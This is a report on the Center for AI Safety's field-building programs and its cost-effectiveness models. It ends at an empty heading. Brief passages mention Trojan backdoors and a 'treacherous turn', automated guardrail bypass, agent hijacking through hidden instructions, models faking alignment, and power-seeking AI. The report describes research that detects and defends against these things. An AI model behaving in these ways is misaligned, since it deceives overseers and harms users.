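# The AI Safety, Ethics and Society course and the Center for AI Safety's field-building programs

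## What programs does the Center for AI Safety run, and where does the course fit?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence, meaning harms, including catastrophes, that would affect whole societies. Dan Hendrycks, who holds a doctorate in computer science from UC Berkeley, directs it. Its review of the year (Center for AI Safety, 2024) divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Its researchers build tests and safeguards for AI models. One test, HarmBench, compares methods of provoking a model into harmful output, and the American and British AI Safety Institutes used it when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. CAIS's advocacy includes a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by more than 700 researchers and public figures. A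 sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or resources of people working on a problem. Inventing a better detector for deceptive models is research, while training fifty students to invent such detectors, or lending them the computers, is field-building. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* describes the center's field-building as "infrastructure and pathways into AI safety". The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, among others, makes the general case for such work. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that field-building has already worked, since AI safety barely existed as a field before 2017 and its papers now appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences. The field has clearly grown, but AI itself advanced enormously over the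 same years and would have drawn some researchers to its dangers anyway, so the growth alone doesn't show how much the field-builders contributed.

AI Safety, Ethics and Society, one of CAIS's field-building programs, is a free online course that has run since 2024. Participants study Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* and discuss it with a facilitator. The course requires no technical training, a departure for CAIS, whose earlier teaching programs were all meant to produce or equip machine-learning researchers.

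### Courses and stipends

Hendrycks spent eight months preparing the first of these, a course on ML safety, which CAIS put online in 2022. ML safety is technical machine-learning research meant to make AI systems safer. According to CAIS's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the course is for people who already know machine learning and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), whether working researchers or undergraduates about to begin research.

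CAIS thought such people had nowhere suitable to start. The best-known course at the time, Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, offered a conceptual overview of the field. No course covered experimental work on actual models or followed a university format, with lectures, readings and assignments. CAIS was most concerned that existing material was generally written for readers already open to the idea that AI might threaten human existence, which an ordinary machine-learning researcher might not be.

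The ML Safety course follows CAIS's division of the subject into four areas:

- Robustness concerns whether a model behaves acceptably in abnormal or hostile conditions.
- Monitoring covers ways of spotting hazards before they grow, such as detecting anomalous inputs or examining a network's inner workings.
- Alignment has many definitions; here it means reducing the hazards that arise when a model pursues the wrong goals.
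- Systemic safety is the use of AI to make the surrounding world better prepared, for instance through cyberdefense or better institutional decisions.

These follow a review of deep learning and a section on hazard analysis, which borrows from the study of accidents in other industries. The course ends with a section on existential risk. In addition to reading, students write code to defend against adversarial inputs and detect tampered networks. Hendrycks left out safety research that had no experimental machine-learning component, even if others rated it highly.

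Anyone could take the ML Safety course alone for free. In summer 2022, CAIS ran ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a program mostly for undergraduates, to give students financial support and the structure to finish the work. Thomas Woodside, the project manager, gave a frank account of the program in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. More than 450 people applied, and CAIS admitted just over 100. They spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning and three on the ML Safety course. An optional final project extended the program to ten weeks. Teaching assistants graded every assignment and held sixteen office hours a week, spread across time zones. Students who finished everything received $4,500 each.

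Sixty-three students graduated. Most of them said they would not have taken part without the stipend, which suggests that it removed a real financial obstacle. Forty-four said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. The survey covered only graduates, who had to complete it to receive their final payment, and not the 41 students who dropped out. MLSS gave technical skills mostly to people who already knew about the field. Before the program, 90% of the graduates had had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the field's early support came, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety.

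It was also hard to run. Applicants had confirmed that they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many had assumed the figure was exaggerated. The odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high for women as for men, with a wide 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. Staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled only for the stipend. Woodside thought the stipend had probably encouraged cheating but was still worth paying because many good students depended on it.

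CAIS did not repeat MLSS in 2023. Its funding had come through a regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The bankruptcy may be why CAIS did not repeat the program, but this is only an inference.

In the fall of 2022 CAIS began a smaller program in place of MLSS. Intro to ML Safety was a facilitated version of the ML Safety course without the weeks of preparatory teaching. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, participants already needed to know deep learning, multivariate calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. They gave about five hours a week for eight weeks, including an hour of group discussion each week. One track was for newcomers and another was for people who knew the arguments about existential risk and wanted to see the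 experimental research. Those who finished received $1,000 if they were eligible to work in the United States; others could take part unpaid. The stipend came to roughly $25 per hour of work, compared with $12 to $17 for MLSS, but the program cost CAIS far less per student.

Intro to ML Safety ran again from February to April 2023 (*Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*) and from June to August (Center for AI Safety, *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*). In its review of that year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) counted about 100 students, researchers and engineers across the two groups. CAIS still lists the program, but it appears to have last run in the summer of 2023.

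The Center for AI Safety offers a $2,000 scholarship to undergraduates and master's students for research in ML safety, according to its *CAIS Field Building* page. The scholarship pays for a student's time, but students must first find their own mentor for the project, which may well be the harder part.

### The compute cluster

Researchers who have the training and the time may still lack the computing power. Much safety research requires experiments on large, recent models, which need many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI models train and run. Companies that develop AI own many GPUs. Renting enough of them is expensive for a university group, and running a large model across them takes engineering skill that a small group may not have. The Center for AI Safety says on its page about the cluster that many researchers outside industry cannot pursue advanced safety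 work.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its own computing cluster in February 2023. ML safety researchers can use it for free, and staff are available to support them. The *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form lists 256 Nvidia A100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, connected by a fast network so that many of them can work on a single job.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster mainly serves established research groups, and students can use it only by joining one. The application form was primarily for professors because capacity was limited, and it later closed. According to the CAIS *Getting Started* guide, a new user should have the principal investigator, who heads the research group, contact an administrator. By September 2025, CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

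By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster and produced 32 papers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had been cited more than 4,000 times. The papers include *The Reversal Curse*, which found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A, and a study showing how to automatically bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. They also include some of CAIS's own work, such as several papers co-authored by Hendrycks. One of these introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of ethical behavior in AI agents, which CAIS also counts among its research achievements.

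These totals do not show how many of the papers would have appeared without free computing. CAIS asked its users a similar question in 2023. Of the labs that answered, 70% said their project would have been impossible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. Their answers are mostly believable, since computing is expensive. But the labs were describing a free service to its provider, and CAIS did not report how many answered.

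### Competitions, workshops and socials

Many machine-learning researchers have the skills and computers to work on AI safety but work on something else. Prizes and conference events are one way to get their attention.

CAIS ran the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. A Trojan is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a neural network by tampering with its training data. The network acts normally until it receives a particular input, then does what the attacker wants. The competition tested how hard Trojans are to find when someone has tried to conceal them. This is an ordinary computer security problem, so researchers could enter without holding any view about the future of AI. CAIS also had a longer-term interest in it because, according to the announcement of the ML Safety course, methods for finding Trojans might help detect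 a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. A second competition in 2023 added a track on red-teaming language models (attacking them to find their weaknesses) and drew more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions.

At the same 2022 conference, CAIS held an ML Safety Workshop for researchers from different areas of machine learning. Earlier that year, at the computer-vision conference ECCV, it had offered three best-paper awards for work on robustness. The awards went to studies of threats such as image changes that people can see and attacks the defender has not met before. Much other research on adversarial attacks considers only tiny changes to an image, measured by an *l*<sub>p</sub> norm and kept below a fixed limit. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records a grant of $1,433,000 for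 prizes in the NeurIPS 2022 safety competitions, a workshop on adversarial robustness and a fellowship for philosophers, but does not list the amount for each.

SafeBench, the largest of the competitions, opened in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Entrants submitted benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models and tracking whether a problem is getting better or worse. Entries could address robustness, monitoring, alignment or safety applications. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the results. The competition received nearly a hundred entries, and the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter issue from spring 2025, named eight winners.

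Three benchmarks won $50,000 each. Cybench tests language models on forty professional-level hacking exercises. AgentDojo tests whether AI agents that use tools can be hijacked by instructions hidden in the data they read, and BackdoorLLM compares ways of planting hidden behavior in language models. Five others won $20,000 each. They test models' ability to exploit flaws in real web applications, their resistance to attacks that combine text and images, their knowledge of their own situation, their understanding of biological laboratory protocols, and how well models that only pretend to be aligned can be detected.

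The winners are serious work. The American and British AI Safety Institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench before it won. But its success is poor evidence that the prize had an effect, because a benchmark good enough for those users might well have existed without a prize.

The socials are informal gatherings at big conferences where people interested in safety can meet. Roughly 300 researchers attended each of two socials in 2023, at ICML and NeurIPS. The 2024 socials at ICML and ICLR drew an estimated 200 or more people in total. CAIS also ran a workshop on the safety of AI agents at NeurIPS in December 2024, which accepted 34 of 51 submitted papers, and held smaller invitation-only meetings. At one in August 2024, 14 professors of hardware security and six other people discussed the governance of AI chips.

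### The programs side by side

CAIS's own list of active projects is out of date in places. It still includes SafeBench, which has paid out its prizes, and a call for questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models whose results CAIS had expected in early 2025. The table gives each program's status as of late 2026, as far as the record shows. The course is among the later entries, which are for people outside machine learning.

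| Program | Audience | Form | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety course | People who know machine learning | Online lectures, readings and assignments | From 2022 | Free online |
| MLSS | Mostly undergraduates | Ten-week summer program with stipend | 2022 | Ended |
| Intro to ML Safety | People who know deep learning | Eight-week facilitated course | 2022–2023 | Still listed; apparently dormant |
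| Student scholarships | Undergraduates and master's students with a mentor | $2,000 award | Not stated | Still listed |
| Compute cluster | Professors and their research groups | Free use of GPUs | From 2023 | Active; restricted entry |
| Trojan detection competitions | Machine-learning researchers | Contests at NeurIPS | 2022, 2023 | Ended |
| SafeBench | Researchers who build benchmarks | $250,000 in prizes | 2024–2025 | Ended |
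| Workshops and socials | Mainly machine-learning researchers | Conference events, some with prizes | From 2022 | Occasional |
| Philosophy Fellowship | Academic philosophers | Seven-month research fellowship | 2023 | Ended |
| **AI Safety, Ethics and Society** | **Anyone; no technical training needed** | **Textbook and facilitated online course** | **From 2024** | **Active** |
| AI and Society Fellowship | Researchers on AI's social effects | Three-month research program | By 2026 | Active |
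| Introduction to AI Safety | General public | Online course with Coursera | By 2026 | Active |

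## How did the Center estimate what its programs were worth?

CAIS commissioned cost-effectiveness models to compare programs as different as MLSS and a conference social, and published them, with their code, in July 2023. A survey of MLSS graduates and a head count at the social could not show which program was the better use of money. The models cover seven programs, some run by other organizations, and are the fullest public account of how CAIS compared different kinds of programs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the models for student programs, and a companion analysis covers programs for professional researchers.

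CAIS called the results a starting point for discussion and did not fully endorse the numbers. Hendrycks gave general guidance early on and made a few checks later. The modelers said they filled in most of the inputs second-hand after "a short moment of thought", then adjusted them for consistency. They published the models so that people who disagree about a program could find the assumption that divides them. That is a fair defense of a rough model, but it gives more reason to study how the totals were calculated than to trust them.

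### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means defending AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. A year on a topic that CAIS considers ten times as relevant counts as ten QARYs, and a year of research by an engineer counts as a tenth of a QARY.

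The modelers did not directly estimate how much each program reduced the risk of extinction. They argued that this would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety, whereas an organization can find out how many researchers it reached and what they now work on.

For each participant, the calculation runs over the 60 years from the start of the program:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>60</sup> (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) d*t*

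Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of the person's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. The modelers treated scientist-equivalence and ability as constant over a career, so both stay outside the integral, while the terms inside can change from year to year. They ran the calculation once with the program and once without it, and counted the difference as the benefit. Dividing this benefit by the cost in millions of dollars gives the cost-effectiveness.

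The Center's simplest example is a program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which gives a scientist-equivalence of 0.02. The program would lead the students to spend the remaining 58 years working on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Every other term equals 1, which means that productivity doesn't vary, nobody leaves AI, and later research is worth as much as research today.

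- Each student produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the program and none without it.
- Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs.
- At a cost of $0.2 million, that is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The program in this example doesn't change the students' 2% chance of becoming scientists, so all of its benefit comes from changing the topic they research.

### MLSS, step by step

The modelers then replaced these simple assumptions with estimates for actual programs, a few at a time, beginning with costs. MLSS had a budget of $330,000 and, with the students' careers unchanged from the example, produced 64 QARYs, or 190 per $1 million. This is higher than the example's 58 only because MLSS cost less per student. At 1.16 QARYs per student, 64 QARYs implies about 55 students at roughly $6,000 each, compared with $20,000 in the example.

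The modelers next factored in the students' chances of a research career. A student had to pursue technical safety work seriously, perhaps through an internship, then get into a leading PhD program or find another way into a strong research institution. The modelers also weighted the jobs students might end up in, giving 10 to a professor, 1 to a scientist and 0.1 to an engineer or a PhD student. These changes raised the estimate for MLSS to 270 per $1 million. The estimate for undergraduate research stipends rose much more, from 560 to 2,600, because the modelers assumed that a stipend improved a student's chances more than MLSS did.

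Adjusting for students' research ability and choice of topic raised the estimate for MLSS to 1,000. The increase came from the topics, since the modelers put average ability at about 0.9, which alone would have lowered the estimate slightly. Even so, they thought MLSS changed its students' future topics relatively little, and they named this as the program's main weakness. This is consistent with Woodside's report that most graduates had encountered AI safety before they applied.

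The last step adjusted for changes in productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research. The estimate for MLSS fell from 1,000 QARYs per $1 million to 19, or 6.4 QARYs for the whole program. Most of the fall comes from the research discount rate, the share of its value that research loses for each year it is delayed, which CAIS set at 20%. An undergraduate with two years of college left might finish a PhD in eight years, when a year of research would be worth 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.17, of a year today. At this rate, an endless career starting now would be worth five years of research today, and one starting in eight years would be worth less than one.

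### Why a social outscored a summer school

The modelers applied the same steps to the other programs. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high-school students that taught reasoning skills and some AI safety. The student group is a composite of several groups at leading universities. For comparison, the modelers also estimated the value of paying an exceptionally able scientist or PhD student to work on Trojans.

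| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Paying a scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Paying a PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
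| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

By this estimate, a dollar spent on the social did about 1,500 times as much good as a dollar spent on MLSS. Most of the gap comes from the social's low cost of about $15 per person, roughly 1/400 of the cost per MLSS student. The benefit per person was only about four times as large, at a little under half a QARY for the social and about 0.12 for MLSS. Many of the people at the social were professors, who each counted as ten scientists and could change their research immediately.

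It is still odd that, by this estimate, an evening social at a conference does four times as much for safety research per person as a summer of full-time study. The modelers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. They assumed that professional programs like this one had a lasting effect of only about 0.05 to 0.1 on the relevance scale, where adversarial robustness is 1. The average would shift by 0.05 if one attendee in 200 moved from irrelevant work to a topic rated 10. For a gathering of about 350 people, the estimate therefore amounts to a guess that one or two changed direction. An ordinary survey could not reliably detect an effect that small, and if the effect were zero, the social would be worth nothing.

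The estimated value of the Trojan Detection Challenge depends on an equally small change. The modelers assumed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already worked on Trojans, which CAIS rated at 10, and that the other half worked on topics rated at 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They assumed that 2% of this group's research would shift to Trojans after the competition. Half of that 2% was already on Trojans, so the average would rise only to 5.15. They expected no shift among engineers, who made up a large share of the entrants.

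CAIS's ratings of topics matter at least as much as these shifts. The modelers considered a similar but hypothetical competition on power aversion, which means building AI systems that do not seek power. It had $15,000 less in prize money and a topic rating of 100. Its estimated value was 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the real competition. The modelers acknowledged that two plausible views about which topics matter could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. For the student programs, large changes to wages, fixed costs or job prospects affected the results far less.

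A score per million dollars can also mislead when the event costs $5,200. CAIS could not have produced 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on a single social, because only a limited number of people at a conference might come. The modelers said that socials scale less well than workshops or prizes and that an organization with a large budget should probably run several kinds of program. Their ranking supports holding a cheap social when there is a suitable conference, but is little help in deciding how to spend the next million dollars.

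### Research now or research later

The discount rate puts student programs at a particular disadvantage, since their participants may not do research for years. CAIS defended the 20% rate by arguing that many research subfields grow exponentially at first, so a good researcher matters more in a field of three people than in a field of three hundred. The modelers suggested that if work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks had begun a year earlier, the field might now be 20% larger. They considered even a 30% rate plausible, and a higher one if very advanced AI was likely to arrive soon.

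Others might argue that the most useful safety research has to wait for more capable models and better concepts. The modelers replied that advanced AI would probably come from deep learning, that the language models of 2023 already showed forms of deception, and that tests of dangerous behavior would remain useful even if the technology changed. These are good reasons not to postpone research, but weaker reasons to assume a constant 20% over sixty years, because no subfield keeps up its early exponential growth for that long.

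The choice of rate makes a large difference. At 20%, one year of research today is worth as much as six years of research eight years from now. If research is instead assumed to become 20% more valuable with each year of waiting, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year of research eight years from now. In the modelers' tests, higher rates favored professional programs, while undergraduate stipends performed best at very low rates. Among the student programs, the student group tied for last at very low rates but came first at very high rates, because some of its members were PhD students already close to doing research.

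An estimate for AI Safety Camp, another program for new researchers, shows how much such figures depend on their assumptions. Its evaluator first assumed that every $30,000 spent produced ten years of research at full present value, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter objected that ten years can't keep their full value under a 20% discount rate, and that CAIS's method gives engineers a much lower weight. The evaluator then discounted the ten years to about 4.5, assumed that half the participants would become scientists, and ignored the other half, which lowered the estimate to about 75.

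### Where the numbers came from

Readers of the models asked mostly about the inputs. One asked how the modelers had estimated how many researchers changed topic because of the social and the workshop. The modelers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programs what participants worked on before and after, then applied CAIS's ratings to those topics. They agreed that this was far from perfect and said they would prefer to survey participants in future. They also argued that the ranking of the programs did not depend heavily on the answers, because the assumed effects on research topics differed about twofold between programs, while cost per head differed about twentyfold.

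The reader was not satisfied and wrote that outsiders could not tell why the practitioners believed what they did. If workshops changed a hundred times as many minds as socials, the ranking would reverse. The reader was right, because the factor of two came from the same practitioners' impressions and so cannot show that the ranking would hold if those impressions were wrong.

Another reader examined the code for the social and was surprised to find about half a QARY of benefit per attendee. The reader suggested that the modelers might have known of an especially valuable collaboration that began there, but no reply appears. For the Atlas Fellowship, the modelers lacked even the organizers' impressions, because the organizers were too busy to help. The modelers therefore leaned toward optimism where they were unsure, but Atlas still ranked last among the programs.

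Readers of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* were also puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 research years. The imaginary scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic rated 10. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student also starts from 100 but is about half as productive, has a weight of 0.1 and works for five years at a discount averaging about one half. That works out to roughly 12.5, while the full model gives 8.7. A later reader found that every ability setting in the code was 1 and asked where the tenfold ability came from, but this question also seems to have gone unanswered.

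### What CAIS did afterwards

When CAIS published the models, it said they had helped it evaluate its programs, but it did not name any decision they had changed. A reader later asked whether the results had changed CAIS's choice of programs and whether it still used the approach, but apparently got no answer.

Some of CAIS's later choices fit the rankings. It kept holding socials and still lists its student scholarship, the program behind the high score for undergraduate stipends, but both began before the models came out. MLSS had already ended by then, and the modelers expected its replacement, Intro to ML Safety, to be better value, though they published no figure for it. SafeBench, with its large prizes, does not fit the rankings. The modelers had estimated that cutting $75,000 from the NeurIPS workshop's awards would roughly double the workshop's cost-effectiveness, from 3,300 to 7,000.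 But Schmidt Sciences paid for the SafeBench prizes, so CAIS may not have been free to spend the money on anything else.

CAIS does not appear to have published another cost-effectiveness estimate. Its December 2023 review of its work, five months after the models, used head counts, papers and user surveys and did not mention QARYs. Its review of 2024 did the same. Neither review reports the follow-up survey of MLSS students that Woodside had planned for spring 2023 and called the real test of the program. Such a survey could have replaced some of the models' guesses about careers. The models may have influenced discussions inside CAIS, but there is no public evidence that they changed what it did.

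### Work outside research

The modelers did not evaluate the AI Safety, Ethics and Society course because it did not exist in July 2023. The QARY would have been a poor measure of it. The modelers considered the metric's narrow focus on researchers its most important limitation, and they acknowledged that it implicitly assigns no value to the labor of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. The formula multiplies its other terms by a labor term, which is zero for anyone who does no research.

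Suppose, as an invented example, that 240 people take a course that is open to everyone and costs $100,000 to run. To match MLSS at 19 QARYs per $1 million, the course would have to produce 1.9 QARYs, or about 0.008 per participant. That is only about 16 hours of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness. But if none of the participants took up research, the course would score zero, even if twenty of them went on to draft AI legislation.

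The modelers suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. An organization that funds both research training and policy training already trades one against the other, and writing down a rate would at least keep those trades consistent. In the invented example, if a year of policy work were worth one QARY, two extra years would be enough to match MLSS, leaving discounting aside. If it were worth 0.1, the weight the modelers gave to engineers, it would take nineteen extra years. The same results could therefore make the course look like a good or bad use of money, depending on a rate that nobody has measured. The modelers also proposed comparing different kinds of program by estimating how research years affect later outcomes, such as the risk of extinction, but this would require the assumptions they had adopted the QARY to avoid.

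A fixed rate also implies that enough of one good can always make up for a lack of the other, but the Center for AI Safety wrote in its review of 2023 that reducing the risks of AI requires both research and regulation. If so, another year of policy work is worth more when researchers have found safeguards that no law yet requires than when lawmakers are willing to act but have no reliable safeguards to require.

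## Why did the Center recruit beyond machine-learning researchers?

CAIS looked beyond machine learning because it thought that making individual AI systems safe would not be enough. A company can build a reliable model and still rush out the next one because a rival is about to release its own. CAIS gave its reasons in several documents, and together they form an argument with four premises:

1. The danger depends on people and institutions as well as models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which announced the textbook and the course, lists AI developers, policy-makers and militaries among those whose decisions matter.
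2. Understanding the danger takes several disciplines. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, names engineering, economics, biology, complex systems and philosophy.
3. No single text had combined them. Hendrycks gives this as his reason for writing the book.
4. People trained in these disciplines will contribute once they have a way in. CAIS came closest to stating this in 2026, when the Center for AI Safety wrote that it expected some of the most important insights to come from economists, legal scholars and researchers in international relations.

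The last premise carries most of the weight in this theory of change, because it predicts what people will do.

Hendrycks held the first belief well before he wrote the textbook. In 2022 he co-wrote a series of posts on "Pragmatic AI Safety", which argued that preventing catastrophes also requires better incentives and a stronger safety culture. He also named his mentoring group at SERI MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, "Interdisciplinary AI Safety". Applicants to the group had to summarize two of the posts, as Kay recorded in *SERI MATS*. But his intended audience was still machine-learning researchers.

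In the fifth post, Hendrycks explained that his earlier paper on open problems in ML safety was for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The ML Safety course also left that subject until the end, whereas the textbook opens with a chapter on catastrophe. Between 2022 and 2024, Hendrycks's audience and his openness about existential risk changed more than his view of the problem.

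### A textbook for several disciplines

The textbook has three parts and eight chapters, and assumes no background in AI or philosophy.

| Part | Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | Malicious use, AI races, organizational failures and rogue AI |
| | 2. AI Fundamentals | How current AI systems work |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | Technical problems in making one system safe |
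| | 4. Safety Engineering | How organizations can prevent accidents, including rare and severe ones |
| | 5. Complex Systems | Why AI systems and societies are hard to predict and control |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | Which goals and values AI systems should have |
| | 7. Collective Action Problems | How competitors produce results that none of them wants |
| | 8. Governance | Rules within companies, within countries and between them |

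Chapter 3 of the textbook covers all four main areas of the ML Safety course in 61 pages. The chapter on collective action problems is the longest, at 84 pages. Hendrycks loosely matches each type of risk in the first chapter to a later chapter, and only rogue AI is matched to chapter 3. He matches malicious use to governance, AI races to collective action problems, and organizational failures to safety engineering.

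Hendrycks thinks most people approach AI risk with models they have never made explicit. He wanted to replace these with well-tested frameworks that apply equally to people, companies, states and AI systems. One is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives company A's first and company B's second.

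| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by rushing and −4 by testing. Each company therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and get 0, although both could have had 3 by testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Game Theory* notes in a review question for students that this can happen even when both companies understand the danger.

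Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for rushing. If both companies are testing, neither has a reason to stop, because rushing against a careful rival would bring 2 instead of 3. But if both are rushing, each gets −2 and would get −4 by switching to testing alone, so they may both keep rushing. Testing is the better choice in every case only if the penalty is above 4. Hendrycks works through a similar change to the original story, in which the two prisoners face extra punishment for informing on each other. How large a penalty to set and who could enforce it are questions more for economists and lawyers than for machine-learning researchers.

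Hendrycks also offers a harsher model of a race, in which two competitors each choose how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate. The one who tolerates more wins, provided the catastrophe doesn't happen. He reports that each will accept a one-in-three chance of an outcome as bad as winning is good. He suggests that companies under market pressure might value winning almost as highly as survival, and so accept a 33% chance of existential catastrophe. He calls this a toy model, and the figure deserves little weight, because a company's owners and staff would survive its bankruptcy and so have good reason to fear extinction much more than bankruptcy.

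Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) had already argued, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and had looked for conditions that would help them cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, accepts the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a nuclear arms race but not of the AI race. The model certainly fails if a carelessly built AI would kill everyone, including its builders. A company that believed this would expect a payoff much lower than 3 from rushing, even against a careful rival, and the main task would be to convince companies of the danger. This is a serious problem for one of the book's examples, but it doesn't refute the first premise, since the outcome still depends on what developers believe and do.

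### The philosophy fellowship

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried recruiting from another discipline for the first time. Its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* explains that philosophers would find a concept that AI safety researchers had left unclear, clarify it using the methods and literature of philosophy, and publish the results to inform strategy. The center's *About Us* calls AI safety's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and names Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers among the philosophers who had already helped develop the field. Their example suggests that philosophers can contribute, but also that some will do so without a special program.

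Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, offered PhD students and postdoctoral researchers $60,000, plus student fees and a housing stipend, to work from January to August 2023. The program later included professors too. Fellows worked full time and could do unrelated research only in their free time. They heard from philosophers such as Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul and from AI researchers at DeepMind. Replying to comments on the announcement, the organizers said they would be excited to run the program again the next year if it went well. CAIS later called it a success but never repeated it for philosophers.

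CAIS has not said what the fellowship cost, and the $1,433,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended also covered other work. The fellowship's news page lists work by about ten philosophers. If all of them received the advertised $60,000, their grants totaled about $600,000, not counting fees and housing.

CAIS at first counted 18 papers from the fellowship. By 2026 it counted more than 25, along with a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*, several workshops and a forthcoming book from Oxford University Press. Hendrycks edited the special issue with one of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Fellows also wrote for newspapers and magazines. Nathaniel Sharadin, for example, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most AI research should not be public.

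Two of the papers are examples of this conceptual clarification. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argued that an AI following standard versions of deontology would not necessarily be safe. Deontology is the view that morality consists of duties and prohibitions rather than producing the best results. It seems a natural source of rules for those who hope that an AI with the right moral rules would be unlikely to harm people seriously.

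J. Dmitri Gallow wrote a paper testing the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps to achieve most goals. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Gallow found that some traditional arguments for this claim may fail in standard decision theory, at least if we know nothing about the AI's goals. They add that the question remains open. Questioning the reasons that people in the field commonly give, as both papers do, is useful even when it doesn't settle the question.

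There is less evidence that the papers informed strategy. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, cites a paper by two fellows as an example of how to analyze a threat. One of those fellows, Simon Goldstein, also co-wrote the discussion of Gallow's result. Citations like these show that philosophers are reading one another's work, but not that an engineer or official has acted differently because of it.

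It is also unclear how much of this work the fellowship caused. According to Rutgers University–Newark, Kirk-Giannini had become interested in emerging technologies as a graduate student and had turned part of his research to AI and ethics. Another fellow, Elliott Thornley, published a draft on February 20, 2023, less than two months into the program, so he probably had the idea before it began. The fellowship may still have given the fellows time and colleagues, and some continued to work on AI safety afterward. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the areas of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most.

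Even a very successful fellowship would be weak evidence that a large introductory course would work. CAIS selected its fellows, paid them to do research full time and surrounded them with specialists, while someone taking the course studies for about five hours a week alongside a job or a degree. The fellowship did show that scholars from outside machine learning can produce relevant work under good conditions. If they had failed, there would have been little reason to expect the course to do better.

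### Economists, lawyers and international relations scholars

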